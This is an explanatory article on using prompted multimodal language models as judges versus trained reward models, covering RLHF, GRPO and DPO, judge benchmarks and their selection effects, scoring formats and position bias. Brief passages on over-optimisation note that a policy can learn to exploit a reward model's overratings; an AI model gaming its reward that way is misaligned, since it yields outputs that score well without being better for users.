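# Using an untrained multimodal language model as a judge versus training a dedicated reward model

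## Reward models and judges for models that read images

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes video, as well as text. Developers usually train one first on large collections of images and text, then on example questions with good answers, and finally on comparisons that show which of two outputs people prefer. This last stage, called alignment to human preferences, requires a way to judge which output is better. Developers can prompt an existing multimodal model to act as the judge, or train a separate reward model on people's past choices. Models that generate images from text also need a way to judge outputs for alignment.

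*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes a photograph of a motorcycle with nobody on it and a question asking for the rider's gender. One answer is that the rider is a woman, and the reference answer is that no one is riding. Together these form a preference pair, in which the photograph and question are the prompt, the reference answer is the chosen output and the other answer is the rejected output.

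The invented rider is a hallucination, which Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, define as a response not factually grounded in the image. Their annotators corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Preference also depends on more than accuracy. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers to pick the answer with less hallucination, and to consider helpfulness only when the answers tied on hallucination. A different instruction would have produced different preference pairs from the same answers.

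### Why people cannot do all the judging

Individual human choices of this kind are cheap. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 of them for $3,000, or 30 cents each. But training keeps producing new answers to judge. Their reinforcement learning stage used about 72,000 prompts, and the model wrote its answers during training, after the annotators had finished.

The number of comparisons also makes human labelling slow. For their Silkie model's dataset, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, gathered 80,000 instructions and sampled answers to each from four models. Four answers make six possible pairs, so the dataset could yield up to 480,000 comparisons. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, report that a careful human check of one pair took about 65 seconds. At that pace, one person would need around 8,700 hours to check the Silkie comparisons, or more than four years of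 full-time work.

### Where the verdicts go

The simplest way to use a judge or reward model is best-of-N sampling, which changes no weights. The policy (the model being aligned) writes N answers to a prompt, the judge or reward model ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) did this for detailed image descriptions in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, with N set to 16 and 64. Best-of-N can return a good answer only if the policy wrote one, and the extra computation is repeated for every request.

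Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the improvement into the policy. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. After that the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

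expected reward − β × (distance between the policy and its starting point)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly it counts. The second term is there because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Push it hard enough and the measured reward goes on rising after real quality has stopped improving, which is over-optimisation.

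A raw score does not show whether an answer was good *for that prompt*, since some prompts are easy. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional model to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the others:

advantage of answer *i* = (reward of *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

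If four answers get rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy shifts towards the first answer and away from the last. Rewards of 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9 give the same advantages. A scorer that adds a little random noise to near-identical answers can therefore shift the policy in a random direction as much as real differences in quality would. If the scorer gives every answer the same mark, it contributes nothing to training. Lambert describes a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so creates a bias towards groups with little variation, but this variant gets a weaker signal from hard prompts where only one or two answers succeed.

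The third use is to label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO takes a fixed set of preference pairs and makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. It needs no separate reward model, and the judge is used only before training starts. In the Silkie project, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The researchers averaged the ratings, used the resulting order to form preference pairs and discarded ties.

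DPO needs only a label for which of two answers is better, while GRPO needs a score for every answer. For GRPO, a judge that can only compare two answers at a time has to run many comparisons per group, and the wins then have to be converted into scores. Mistakes probably have different consequences too. An error in a DPO dataset is limited to one label, but in reinforcement learning the policy can learn to produce more of whatever kind of answer the scorer overrates.

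### The untrained judge and two kinds of reward model

An **untrained judge** is a multimodal language model that is prompted to judge outputs but has not been trained to do so. It has had all its ordinary training and may be among the strongest models available. Outsiders cannot always check that a closed commercial model is untrained in this sense, because its developer may have included judging examples without announcing it. The judge receives written instructions, the image, the question and one or more answers, and it produces text from which a program extracts the verdict. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three formats: a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer, a choice between two answers with ties allowed, and a ranking of a whole batch of answers. Prompts often ask for an analysis before the verdict.

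A **scalar reward model** takes the image, the question and one answer, and returns a single number without giving reasons. Developers build it from an existing multimodal model, the backbone, by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small scoring head. In Sun and colleagues' reward model, the head takes as input the backbone's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) of the answer. Training on preference pairs then uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the better answer's score above the worse one's. Lambert points out that only the differences between scores are meaningful, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

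A **trained generative judge** keeps the backbone's ability to write. It typically takes the image, the question and two answers, as an untrained judge does in a pair comparison, and outputs text that names the winner. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. R1-Reward writes out its reasoning and then "1" or "2", while the judge for ByteDance's Seed-1.5-VL writes only the digit. Developers can train such a judge by raising the probability of the correct label or by reinforcement learning. In the set-up that *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, the judge earns one point for a verdict that matches the preference label and another for keeping to the required format. In hybrid designs, a model writes a critique of an answer and a scoring head turns the critique into a number.

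The literature does not consistently distinguish "judges" from "reward models". The "generative reward models" that Li and colleagues evaluate in *VL-RewardBench* are mostly ordinary models prompted to judge. *Learning What Matters* (2026) uses the same term for trained critics such as LLaVA-Critic and gives "VLM-as-a-Judge" (VLM for vision-language model) as a synonym. Readers therefore have to check whether each model was trained to judge.

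### What the image adds

Both answers in the motorcycle pair are on topic, so a judge must see the photograph correctly to choose between them. It could follow its instructions and reason correctly but still choose the answer that mentions a woman because its image encoder missed the empty seat. Text-only judges can also lack a fact, but they receive the text they are judging intact.

A judge that shares a backbone with the policy can miss the policy's errors. Sun and colleagues started their reward model from the same kind of model as the policy, and in early experiments it sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. They attributed this to poor alignment between vision and language in the starting model. To compensate, they gave the reward model written facts about the image, such as five human-written captions, during both training and use. This helps when captions exist, but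 a new photograph from a user generally has none.

To build their benchmark, Li, Wei and colleagues looked for pairs that four small multimodal models all misjudged, had people verify them, and tagged the error in 895 cases. In 531 of these (59%), the error was about whether an object was present. The models were small ones from 2024 and the selection favoured hard cases, so the figure does not show how common such errors are in general. It does suggest that the invented rider is typical of what a judge is likely to miss.

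When the policy generates images instead of reading them, the prompt is a caption and the two outputs are pictures. The judge has to inspect both pictures and decide which fits the caption better. Wang and colleagues use a single definition for both tasks, a reward for output *y* given input *x*, and train one reward model for both.

### From text to images

Lambert traces the modern method to work in 2017 by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using human choices between short clips of gameplay. By 2019 researchers were applying the idea to language models, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous. In 2023 the chat evaluation MT-Bench popularised a prompt that asks a language model to act as an impartial judge of two answers. Because preference data was expensive, many developers began to use such prompts instead of reward models to create it.

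Researchers applied both approaches to image-reading models within a few months of each other. In August 2023, Gunjal and colleagues trained reward models to detect hallucinations, using human labels on parts of each description rather than preference pairs. A month later, Sun and colleagues introduced LLaVA-RLHF, which they described as the first large multimodal model trained with RLHF. In December 2023, Li and colleagues' Silkie project instead prompted GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading model, to rate answers for helpfulness, ethical considerations and "visual faithfulness", a criterion they added that text-only schemes had not needed. That same month, Yu and colleagues had people correct answers directly, arguing that rankings of long answers are ambiguous and that corrections show exactly which words were wrong.

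*VLFeedback* (2024), a later paper on the Silkie dataset, cautions that GPT-4V, which labelled the data, may favour wordy but inaccurate answers, and that this bias could carry over into models trained on its labels. By then, Chen and colleagues had begun to measure how closely prompted multimodal models agree with people. Researchers later began training models specifically to act as judges.

For image generation, trained scorers came first. According to *Z-Reward* (2026), early ones such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 mostly used encoders similar to CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and later ones used full multimodal backbones with a scoring head.

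Researchers still don't agree on how to design trained reward models. Wang and colleagues describe a recent shift in standard practice from scalar models to generative ones. Zhang and colleagues compared both and built a scalar model, largely because it is simpler and takes less compute to run during reinforcement learning. Prompting and training can also overlap. Zhang and colleagues' default training data of roughly 200,000 preference pairs includes pairs from VLFeedback, so their reward models learned partly from the verdicts of an untrained judge.

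## How untrained judges score on benchmarks, and what the scores measure

A benchmark for judges is a collection of preference pairs with labels that people have checked. The judge picks the better answer in each pair without seeing the label. Its accuracy is the share of pairs where its pick matches the label, and random guessing gives about 50%. Researchers have mostly used four benchmarks, all from 2024 and 2025. These differ so much in how their pairs were chosen that 60% on one can be a better result than 70% on another.

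### VL-RewardBench and its hard pairs

Li, Wei and colleagues released VL-RewardBench in late 2024. To find answer pairs that would stay difficult as models improved, they had four small open models judge pairs from five existing preference datasets. Each model had about 7 billion (7B) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted. The researchers kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong.

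People then checked these pairs and discarded three-quarters of them because the label was wrong, the two answers differed only in style, the image was poor, or the pair needed specialist knowledge. A high discard rate was to be expected, because selecting pairs that several judges got wrong also selects mislabelled pairs, where a judge that reads the image correctly is marked wrong. That left 932 pairs, 749 about hallucination and 183 about general requests.

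Another 318 pairs test reasoning and bring the total to 1,250. Their questions come from a college-level exam set and a visual mathematics set. Commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people verified them. The four small models were not used to choose these pairs.

Li, Wei and colleagues tested 16 models, taking a majority of five verdicts on each pair. These are the overall accuracies of some of them, as of late 2024:

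| Judge | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.2-90B (Meta, open) | 56.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 41.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (Alibaba, open) | 39.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (Alibaba, open) | 28.3% |

Hallucination pairs dominate this overall figure, so the researchers also recommend a macro average, the plain mean of the three categories. On that measure GPT-4o scored 62.4% and Qwen2-VL-7B 33.9%.

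### How a good judge can score below 50%

Random guessing would score about 50% on any set of pairs, however hard. The way the researchers selected the pairs explains most of why a judge scored as low as 28%, which would otherwise suggest that its preferences were reversed.

Suppose a hypothetical judge is right on 900 of 1,000 pairs, but wrong on 40 of the 60 pairs that all the small models missed. It would score 33% on a benchmark made of those 60 pairs, though it is right on 880 of the other 940, or 94%. Reversing all its verdicts would raise its benchmark score to 67% and cut its accuracy on the full set to 10%.

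However, the filter lowers a judge's score only if the judge tends to fail on the same pairs as the small models, as this one does. If its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it would still be right on about 54 of the 60 pairs. A low score on VL-RewardBench is therefore evidence that a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as small models from 2024, but it is little evidence of how often the judge errs on ordinary pairs.

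Li, Wei and colleagues measured the effect by drawing pairs at random from the same source datasets. The right-hand column below averages the two filtered categories and leaves out reasoning.

| Judge (2024) | Random pairs | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.3% | 53.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 70.2% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.6% | 25.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.1% | 26.2% |

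On random pairs, the two Gemini models were right about 95% of the time and the small models about two-thirds of the time. The Gemini scores probably overstate how well those models would judge answers in alignment work, because one of the source datasets made its worse answers by inserting errors into good descriptions. Such errors may be easier to spot than the differences between two answers from the same policy.

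Another reason for Qwen2-VL-7B's low score is that it was one of the four models in the filter, so the benchmark consists largely of pairs it had already got wrong. It scored about 22% on the 932 filtered pairs and 51.1% on the reasoning pairs, which it had not helped select. It presumably got some of the filtered pairs right because its verdicts vary from run to run. But the models do share blind spots, since Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model that was not in the filter, scored 22.4% on the hallucination pairs.

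### Two benchmarks without a hard-pair filter

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) put together 5,211 preference pairs for *Multimodal RewardBench*, covering general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. They did not use a panel of models to remove easy pairs.

The researchers also controlled difficulty by how they chose the answers. For each knowledge and mathematics question, they sampled ten answers from a single model and paired one that reached the right result with one that didn't, so that a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. They dropped questions on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Experts, who were paid $250 an hour, then read the reasoning behind the correct answers and rejected about 40% of the remaining examples for flawed reasoning.

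In December 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest at 72.0%, with GPT-4o at 71.5%. Llama-3.2-90B scored 62.4%, Llama-3.2-11B scored 52.4%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model, scored 48.9%. Even after the researchers had refined the instructions, three human annotators all agreed on whether an answer was correct only 75% of the time.

One part of this benchmark, a set of 508 pairs about social bias, produced scores far below chance without any filter. The questions include whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor. The right answer is "unclear", and the rejected answer picks one of the two. Llama-3.2-11B chose correctly on 20.9% of these pairs, against 94.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because every pair has this form, a judge that prefers a definite answer will fail on nearly all of them.

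The bias pairs can also distort the overall score. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained small scoring heads on frozen models from 2B to 32B. The 2B version scored 99.8% on the bias pairs and the 8B version 18.7%. They traced the difference to answer length, which the two heads weighted in opposite directions. This gap put the 2B version ahead overall, 70.8% to 65.9%, although the 8B version did better on the other categories taken together. They used the 4,711 publicly released pairs, which exclude 500 toxicity pairs because of a restrictive licence. GPT-4o scores 72.8% on the public pairs and 71.5% with the toxicity pairs included, so papers that quote either figure are describing the same verdicts.

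The MM-RLHF reward benchmark is much smaller, with 170 pairs of answers. To build it, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, drew ten examples at random from each category of their human-labelled dataset, which covers images, video and safety. Each example has several ranked answers, which are compared in pairs. *MM-RLHF* reports ordinary accuracy and a stricter measure, Acc+, which gives credit for an example only if the judge orders every pair in it correctly. A judge that gets each pair right 74% of the time, independently, would get all the pairs right in about 41% of examples with three pairs.

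GPT-4o scored 74% on ordinary accuracy and 50% on Acc+. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained for judging, scored 24% and 7%. Random sampling does not explain a score so far below 50%, and the same model was right on 66% of Li, Wei and colleagues' random pairs. Counting tied scores or unusable verdicts as errors may explain part of the gap. With only 170 pairs, chance alone can also move a score of 74% by six or seven points in either direction, compared with less than three points for GPT-4o's score on VL-RewardBench.

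### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, is the newest of the four benchmarks and also covers models that produce images. It has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing a mixed sequence of text and images, and reasoning about images. The outputs came from 23 models and agents, including the strongest image generators of 2025.

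For the first three tasks, the researchers removed easy pairs using a panel of nine judges, ranging from the 4B version of Google's open model Gemma 3 to GPT-5. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair, and the researchers discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This filter removes pairs the panel agrees on, whether the panel is right or wrong, while the VL-RewardBench filter keeps pairs that the small models agree on and get wrong. The new filter therefore tends to pull scores towards 50% and is less likely to push them below it.

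Three annotators then compared the outputs in each remaining pair. The researchers dropped pairs on which the ratings were far apart, close to the midpoint or tied, and kept about half. Annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time on the pairs that were kept. For the reasoning pairs, three annotators instead checked each answer's reasoning, and the preferred answer had to satisfy all of them.

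People often treat human agreement, which is above 90%, as the level judges should reach. For the three generation tasks, this comparison favors people, because the selection removed pairs that were easy for judges and pairs that were hard for people. The gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of pairs.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3% over the four tasks, GPT-5 72.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 64.6%. GPT-4o averaged 59.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50.9%. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from the reasoning task, where it scored 79.5% to GPT-5's 70.2%. On the other three tasks, the gap was between one and four points.

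Scores near 50% are hard to interpret on this benchmark. It counts both orderings of each pair, so a judge that always picks the first output is right once and wrong once per pair and scores exactly 50%, about the same as a judge that guesses at random. A judge that declares a tie is always wrong, since the benchmark has no tied pairs.

For alignment, separate scores for same-model and different-model pairs may be more useful than the average. In best-of-N and GRPO, the judge compares outputs from the same model, and 57% of the benchmark's pairs are of that kind. These pairs are harder to judge. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4% of them, compared with 79.7% of pairs from two different models.

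### The same judge under different set-ups

Changing how the judge gives its verdict can shift its score by more than a new generation of models does. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes a test on VL-RewardBench in which each judge scored the two answers separately, and the higher-scoring answer counted as its choice. GPT-4o reached 79.9%, compared with 65.4% for direct comparison in the VL-RewardBench paper's abstract (65.8% in its results table). Llama-3.2-11B reached 76.6%, compared with about 40% in published results. The researchers don't present their figures as VL-RewardBench scores, because readers would compare them with a leaderboard that uses a different protocol.

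The Qwen3-VL models show a similar spread. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, prompted them for a verdict and report macro averages on VL-RewardBench of 61.4% for the 4B model and 64.7% for the 8B. Li, Fan and colleagues instead took the answer to which the model assigned the higher likelihood, and the same two models scored 51.8% and 52.5%, hardly better than guessing. Both sets of figures describe "untrained Qwen3-VL", so researchers could make their own trained model look better by choosing the lower set as the baseline.

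Small differences between judges' scores mean little. Li, Fan and colleagues calculate that Multimodal RewardBench would need 13 times as many pairs as are public to distinguish their largest model, which scores 73.3%, from GPT-4o, which scores 72.8%.

### What a poor score means for different judges

The table below gives scores for untrained judges by model release year. The VL-RewardBench figures are macro averages. In the first two columns, the 2024 models' scores come from Li, Wei and colleagues and from Yasunaga and colleagues, and the 2025 models' scores come from Yang and colleagues, who published them in April 2026. All figures in the last column come from Hu and colleagues.

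| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 42.8% | 52.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 66.7% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 64.7% | 71.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 67.1% | 79.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 53.6% | 72.0% | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 62.4% | 71.5% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 68.6% | 78.2% | – |
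| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 70.5% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.0% | 64.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | – | – | 76.3% |

Small open models were poor judges in 2024 by most measures. They did worse than chance on VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs and were often close to chance on Multimodal RewardBench. Their successors score much higher on these older tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 66.7% on VL-RewardBench, about twice Qwen2-VL-7B's score, though some of that gain may be because Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the models used to select the pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B was itself on the filtering panel, it scores at chance. The tasks also differ, since three of the four involve judging generated images, but it scored only 47.5% on the reasoning task. A good VL-RewardBench score is therefore little reassurance for a developer who plans to use a model of this size as an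 untrained judge.

The frontier models of 2024 did less badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on about 95% of ordinary pairs but missed roughly a third of the hard ones. Newer models soon overtook this group. *Learning What Matters* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 66.3% overall on VL-RewardBench, 11 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The outputs that judges have to compare also improved. GPT-4o scored only 59.7% on the 2025 outputs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer suitable for evaluating frontier multimodal models. Papers that compare a new reward model only with GPT-4o are therefore using a weak baseline.

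**The frontier models of 2025** mostly score between 70% and 82% on pairs that the benchmarks' makers selected or built to be difficult. They still disagree with people on about a quarter of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, so using their verdicts as rewards would introduce a lot of noise. GPT-5's 64.6% on Multimodal RewardBench is odd because it is seven points below GPT-4o's score from 2024, while GPT-5 leads by more than 12 points on the other two benchmarks in the table. A difference in set-up seems a likelier cause than a real decline. On the MM-RLHF benchmark, Yang and colleagues put GPT-5 at 71.8% and the far smaller Qwen3-VL-4B at 80.0%, but with only 170 pairs, that gap could be mostly chance.

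**Models released in 2026.** The commercial judges in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on later ones comes from a related task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The judges read records of AI agents operating computers, up to 100 steps long with a screenshot at each step, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Because this task doesn't involve comparing pairs, the scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

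The leading models did adequately on the full set of 1,019 records. On a hard subset of 284, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. Selection again explains much of the drop. This time the researchers drew most of the subset from records on which their three annotators had disagreed, and two senior reviewers settled the labels together. A single human reader would presumably score well below 100% on those records too.

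## How a prompted model reaches a verdict

To judge the motorcycle pair discussed earlier, the model receives a prompt containing the photograph, the question, the two answers labelled A and B, and instructions for choosing between them.

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) uses a typical prompt. It contains the same three criteria as the Silkie project, including visual faithfulness, along with a note that a longer response is not necessarily better and an instruction to penalise claims that the image doesn't support. Hu and colleagues instead wrote a separate prompt for each task, close to the guidelines their human annotators followed. For generated images, those guidelines cover faithfulness to the request, flaws such as the wrong number of fingers, and misspelled text.

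An image encoder turns the photograph into a sequence of vectors, which the model processes together with the text. The model then writes its reply one token at a time. Any analysis it writes first becomes part of the input for the verdict, so if it mistakenly writes that a woman is sitting on the motorcycle, it will probably choose the wrong answer.

Finally, a program searches the reply for the verdict, which the prompt asks for in a fixed format such as a letter in brackets. For *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues tested judges that give scores, and took the last digit in each reply as the score. They checked 100 replies per judge by hand and found no extraction errors, but warn that the method may be less reliable with other output formats. Some models can't produce the required format. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had to ask the open models LLaVA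 and CogVLM for only a verdict, because these models couldn't produce an analysis followed by a judgement.

### Ways to extract the verdict

When a prompted model compares two outputs, it usually gives its verdict as a letter. Each pair takes one call, so comparing every pair among eight outputs takes 28 calls. For best-of-N with eight candidates, Hu and colleagues used a knockout tournament, which needs only seven calls, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate.

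**A score** for each of eight outputs takes eight calls and gives the numbers GRPO requires. On a five-point scale, though, some of the eight must tie. Separate scores can still work well for choosing between two answers, as in the VL-RewardBench test described earlier, where GPT-4o reached 79.9% using them.

Ranking all the outputs takes one call, but the judge has to compare them all at once.

The probabilities a model assigns to the possible verdicts give a finer measure than the verdict it writes. Before the model writes a digit as its score, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. If it gives 70% to a score of 4 and 30% to a score of 5, the expected score is 4.3. Another answer might get 60% and 40%, for an expected score of 4.4. The model would most likely write 4 both times, but the second answer has a higher expected score.

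Using the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, works less well when the model is very confident. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on a single score for 83% of the answers it judged, so its expected scores would rarely be far from whole numbers. The small probabilities on the other digits still carried some information about how people had scored the answers. Access is another obstacle, since providers differ in how much of this probability data they release.

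VQAScore rates a generated image by the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model, its scores matched human preferences on 58.3% of Hu and colleagues' image-generation pairs. The same model matched them on 50.4% when prompted to compare the two images directly. Neither method involved training on preferences, so the difference of about eight points came from changing the question and the way of reading the answer.

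A developer can also measure the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, as in the test where Qwen3-VL models scored barely above chance. That probability reflects how likely the model is to write the answer itself, not whether the answer is good.

### The 2024 study of pairs, scores and rankings

Chen and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these formats for multimodal judges. They collected 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets and had six models write about 17,000 responses. They then compared the judges' verdicts with those of six annotators, all co-authors of the paper.

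GPT-4V, the best judge, agreed with the annotators on 77.3% of pairs without ties and 63.6% with them. It did much worse at scoring, with an average correlation of 0.49 between its scores and the human ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Google's Gemini reached only 0.30, largely because it gave most answers about 4 out of 5. For rankings, the researchers measured how many edits would turn the judge's order into the human one, on a scale where 0 means identical. GPT-4V averaged 0.36 and LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 0.60.

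The researchers concluded that multimodal models' judgements were close to people's when comparing pairs, but far from them when giving scores or rankings. The models were also more consistent on pairs than on scores or rankings. When the researchers repeated each judgement six times, GPT-4V gave the same verdict in more than half the runs for 67.5% of pairs, 61.1% of scores and 41.8% of rankings. Gemini did so for 5.4% of scores.

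The result for pairs is weaker evidence of visual judgement than it seems. On a sample of 425 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 86.8% of the time, excluding ties, without seeing the image. With a written description of the image, it agreed 87.8% of the time. The text of the answers was apparently enough to judge most of these pairs, though it would not be enough for a pair like the motorcycle one.

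All the models in this study are now obsolete, but scoring has remained difficult. Kumar and colleagues tested newer judges on the same benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human score exactly on 32.1% of answers and came within one point on 70.3%. For Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open Microsoft model, the figures were 34.2% and 76.1%. These results are poor, because a judge that gave every answer a 4 would have matched the human score exactly on 31% (1,791 of 5,716) and come within one point on 76%.

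Such a judge would be useless for choosing between answers, whereas the real ones had some ability to do so. Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the human scores. Both judges scored bad answers too high and excellent answers too low. Answers that people scored 1 received an average of about 1.9 from Gemini and 3.0 from Phi-4. Some of this is inevitable, because a judge can only err upwards on an answer that deserves a 1. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models on scoring clock drawings from 0 to 5 and also reports a bias towards the middle of the scale.

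The human scores are noisy too, since each came from one annotator. On a captioning benchmark that averages several people's scores, LLaVA-Critic-7B, a judge trained for the task, matched them 80.9% of the time, up from 32.2%. But cleaner labels alone don't make an untrained judge's scores reliable, since Phi-4, which had no such training, had a correlation of only 0.13 with people on the same benchmark.

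A simpler scale doesn't solve the problem either. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a Gemini judge marked single outputs as correct or incorrect and agreed with people on 66.5% of the outputs that involved images. Chance agreement would have been close to 50%.

A judge's scores can look much better when averaged over many answers. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (Shih, Wu and Chen, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the reference answers and had it score three models' outputs from 0 to 5. On 50 image questions, it gave Gemini 2.5 an average of 3.94, while three people gave averages of 3.46, 3.82 and 3.98. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, which helps a developer compare models. This doesn't help best-of-N or GRPO, which use the individual scores.

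### Position bias

Judges that see several outputs at once can favour one because of its position in the prompt. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA returned the sequence "ABCD" in 88.2% of its replies when the ranking prompt contained it as an example. LLaVA and CogVLM also favoured a fixed position when comparing pairs.

The standard test for position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the outputs the second time. Suppose a judge picks the better output in both orders on 40 of 100 pairs, and picks whichever output comes first on the other 60. It is right twice on each of the 40 pairs and once on each of the other 60, so 140 of its 200 verdicts are correct. Its accuracy is 70%, although it is right in both orders on only 40% of pairs.

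*Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls this stricter measure pair accuracy and reports it alongside ordinary accuracy for multimodal judges. The two can differ a lot. Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 is an average over both orders, so its pair accuracy could be anywhere from 53% to 76%.

Pair accuracy penalizes position bias more than random guessing. If the judge in the example guessed at random on the 60 pairs where it couldn't identify the better response, it would still score 70% on ordinary accuracy. But it would get about 15 of those pairs right in both orders by luck, for a pair accuracy of 55%. That is higher than the position-biased judge's pair accuracy, even though both judges can identify the better response in the same number of pairs.

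Most recent measurements of position bias come from judges of text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4B Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, shown in both orders. The share of pairs on which a judge picked the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, so large models are affected too. Inconsistency somewhat overstates position bias, though, because a judge that samples its replies can also change its verdict by chance.

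The direction of the bias varies as well. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries for which the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of them, and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and didn't strongly favour either position. In audio comparisons, *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first recording, while SpeechJudge, a model trained for judging, favoured the second. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that judges favour whatever comes first.

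Randomising the order of the outputs takes no extra computation and stops the bias from consistently favouring one source, such as a new model that always appears second, but it doesn't improve individual verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many model calls but shows which verdicts depend on position. A developer can discard the affected pairs when labelling data for DPO, or count them as ties for GRPO. Scoring each output in its own prompt avoids the bias because the judge sees only one output at a time.

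### What majority voting buys

Because a judge's replies vary from run to run, a developer can ask the same question several times and take the majority verdict. In theory, if each vote independently had a 60% chance of being right on every pair, the majority verdict would be right 68% of the time with five votes and 73% with nine.

The measured gains are much smaller. On VL-RewardBench, Li, Wei and colleagues varied the number of votes from one to nine, randomising the order of the answers each time. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed about the same. With five votes instead of one, the open models Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B scored 1.7 and 2.6 points lower.

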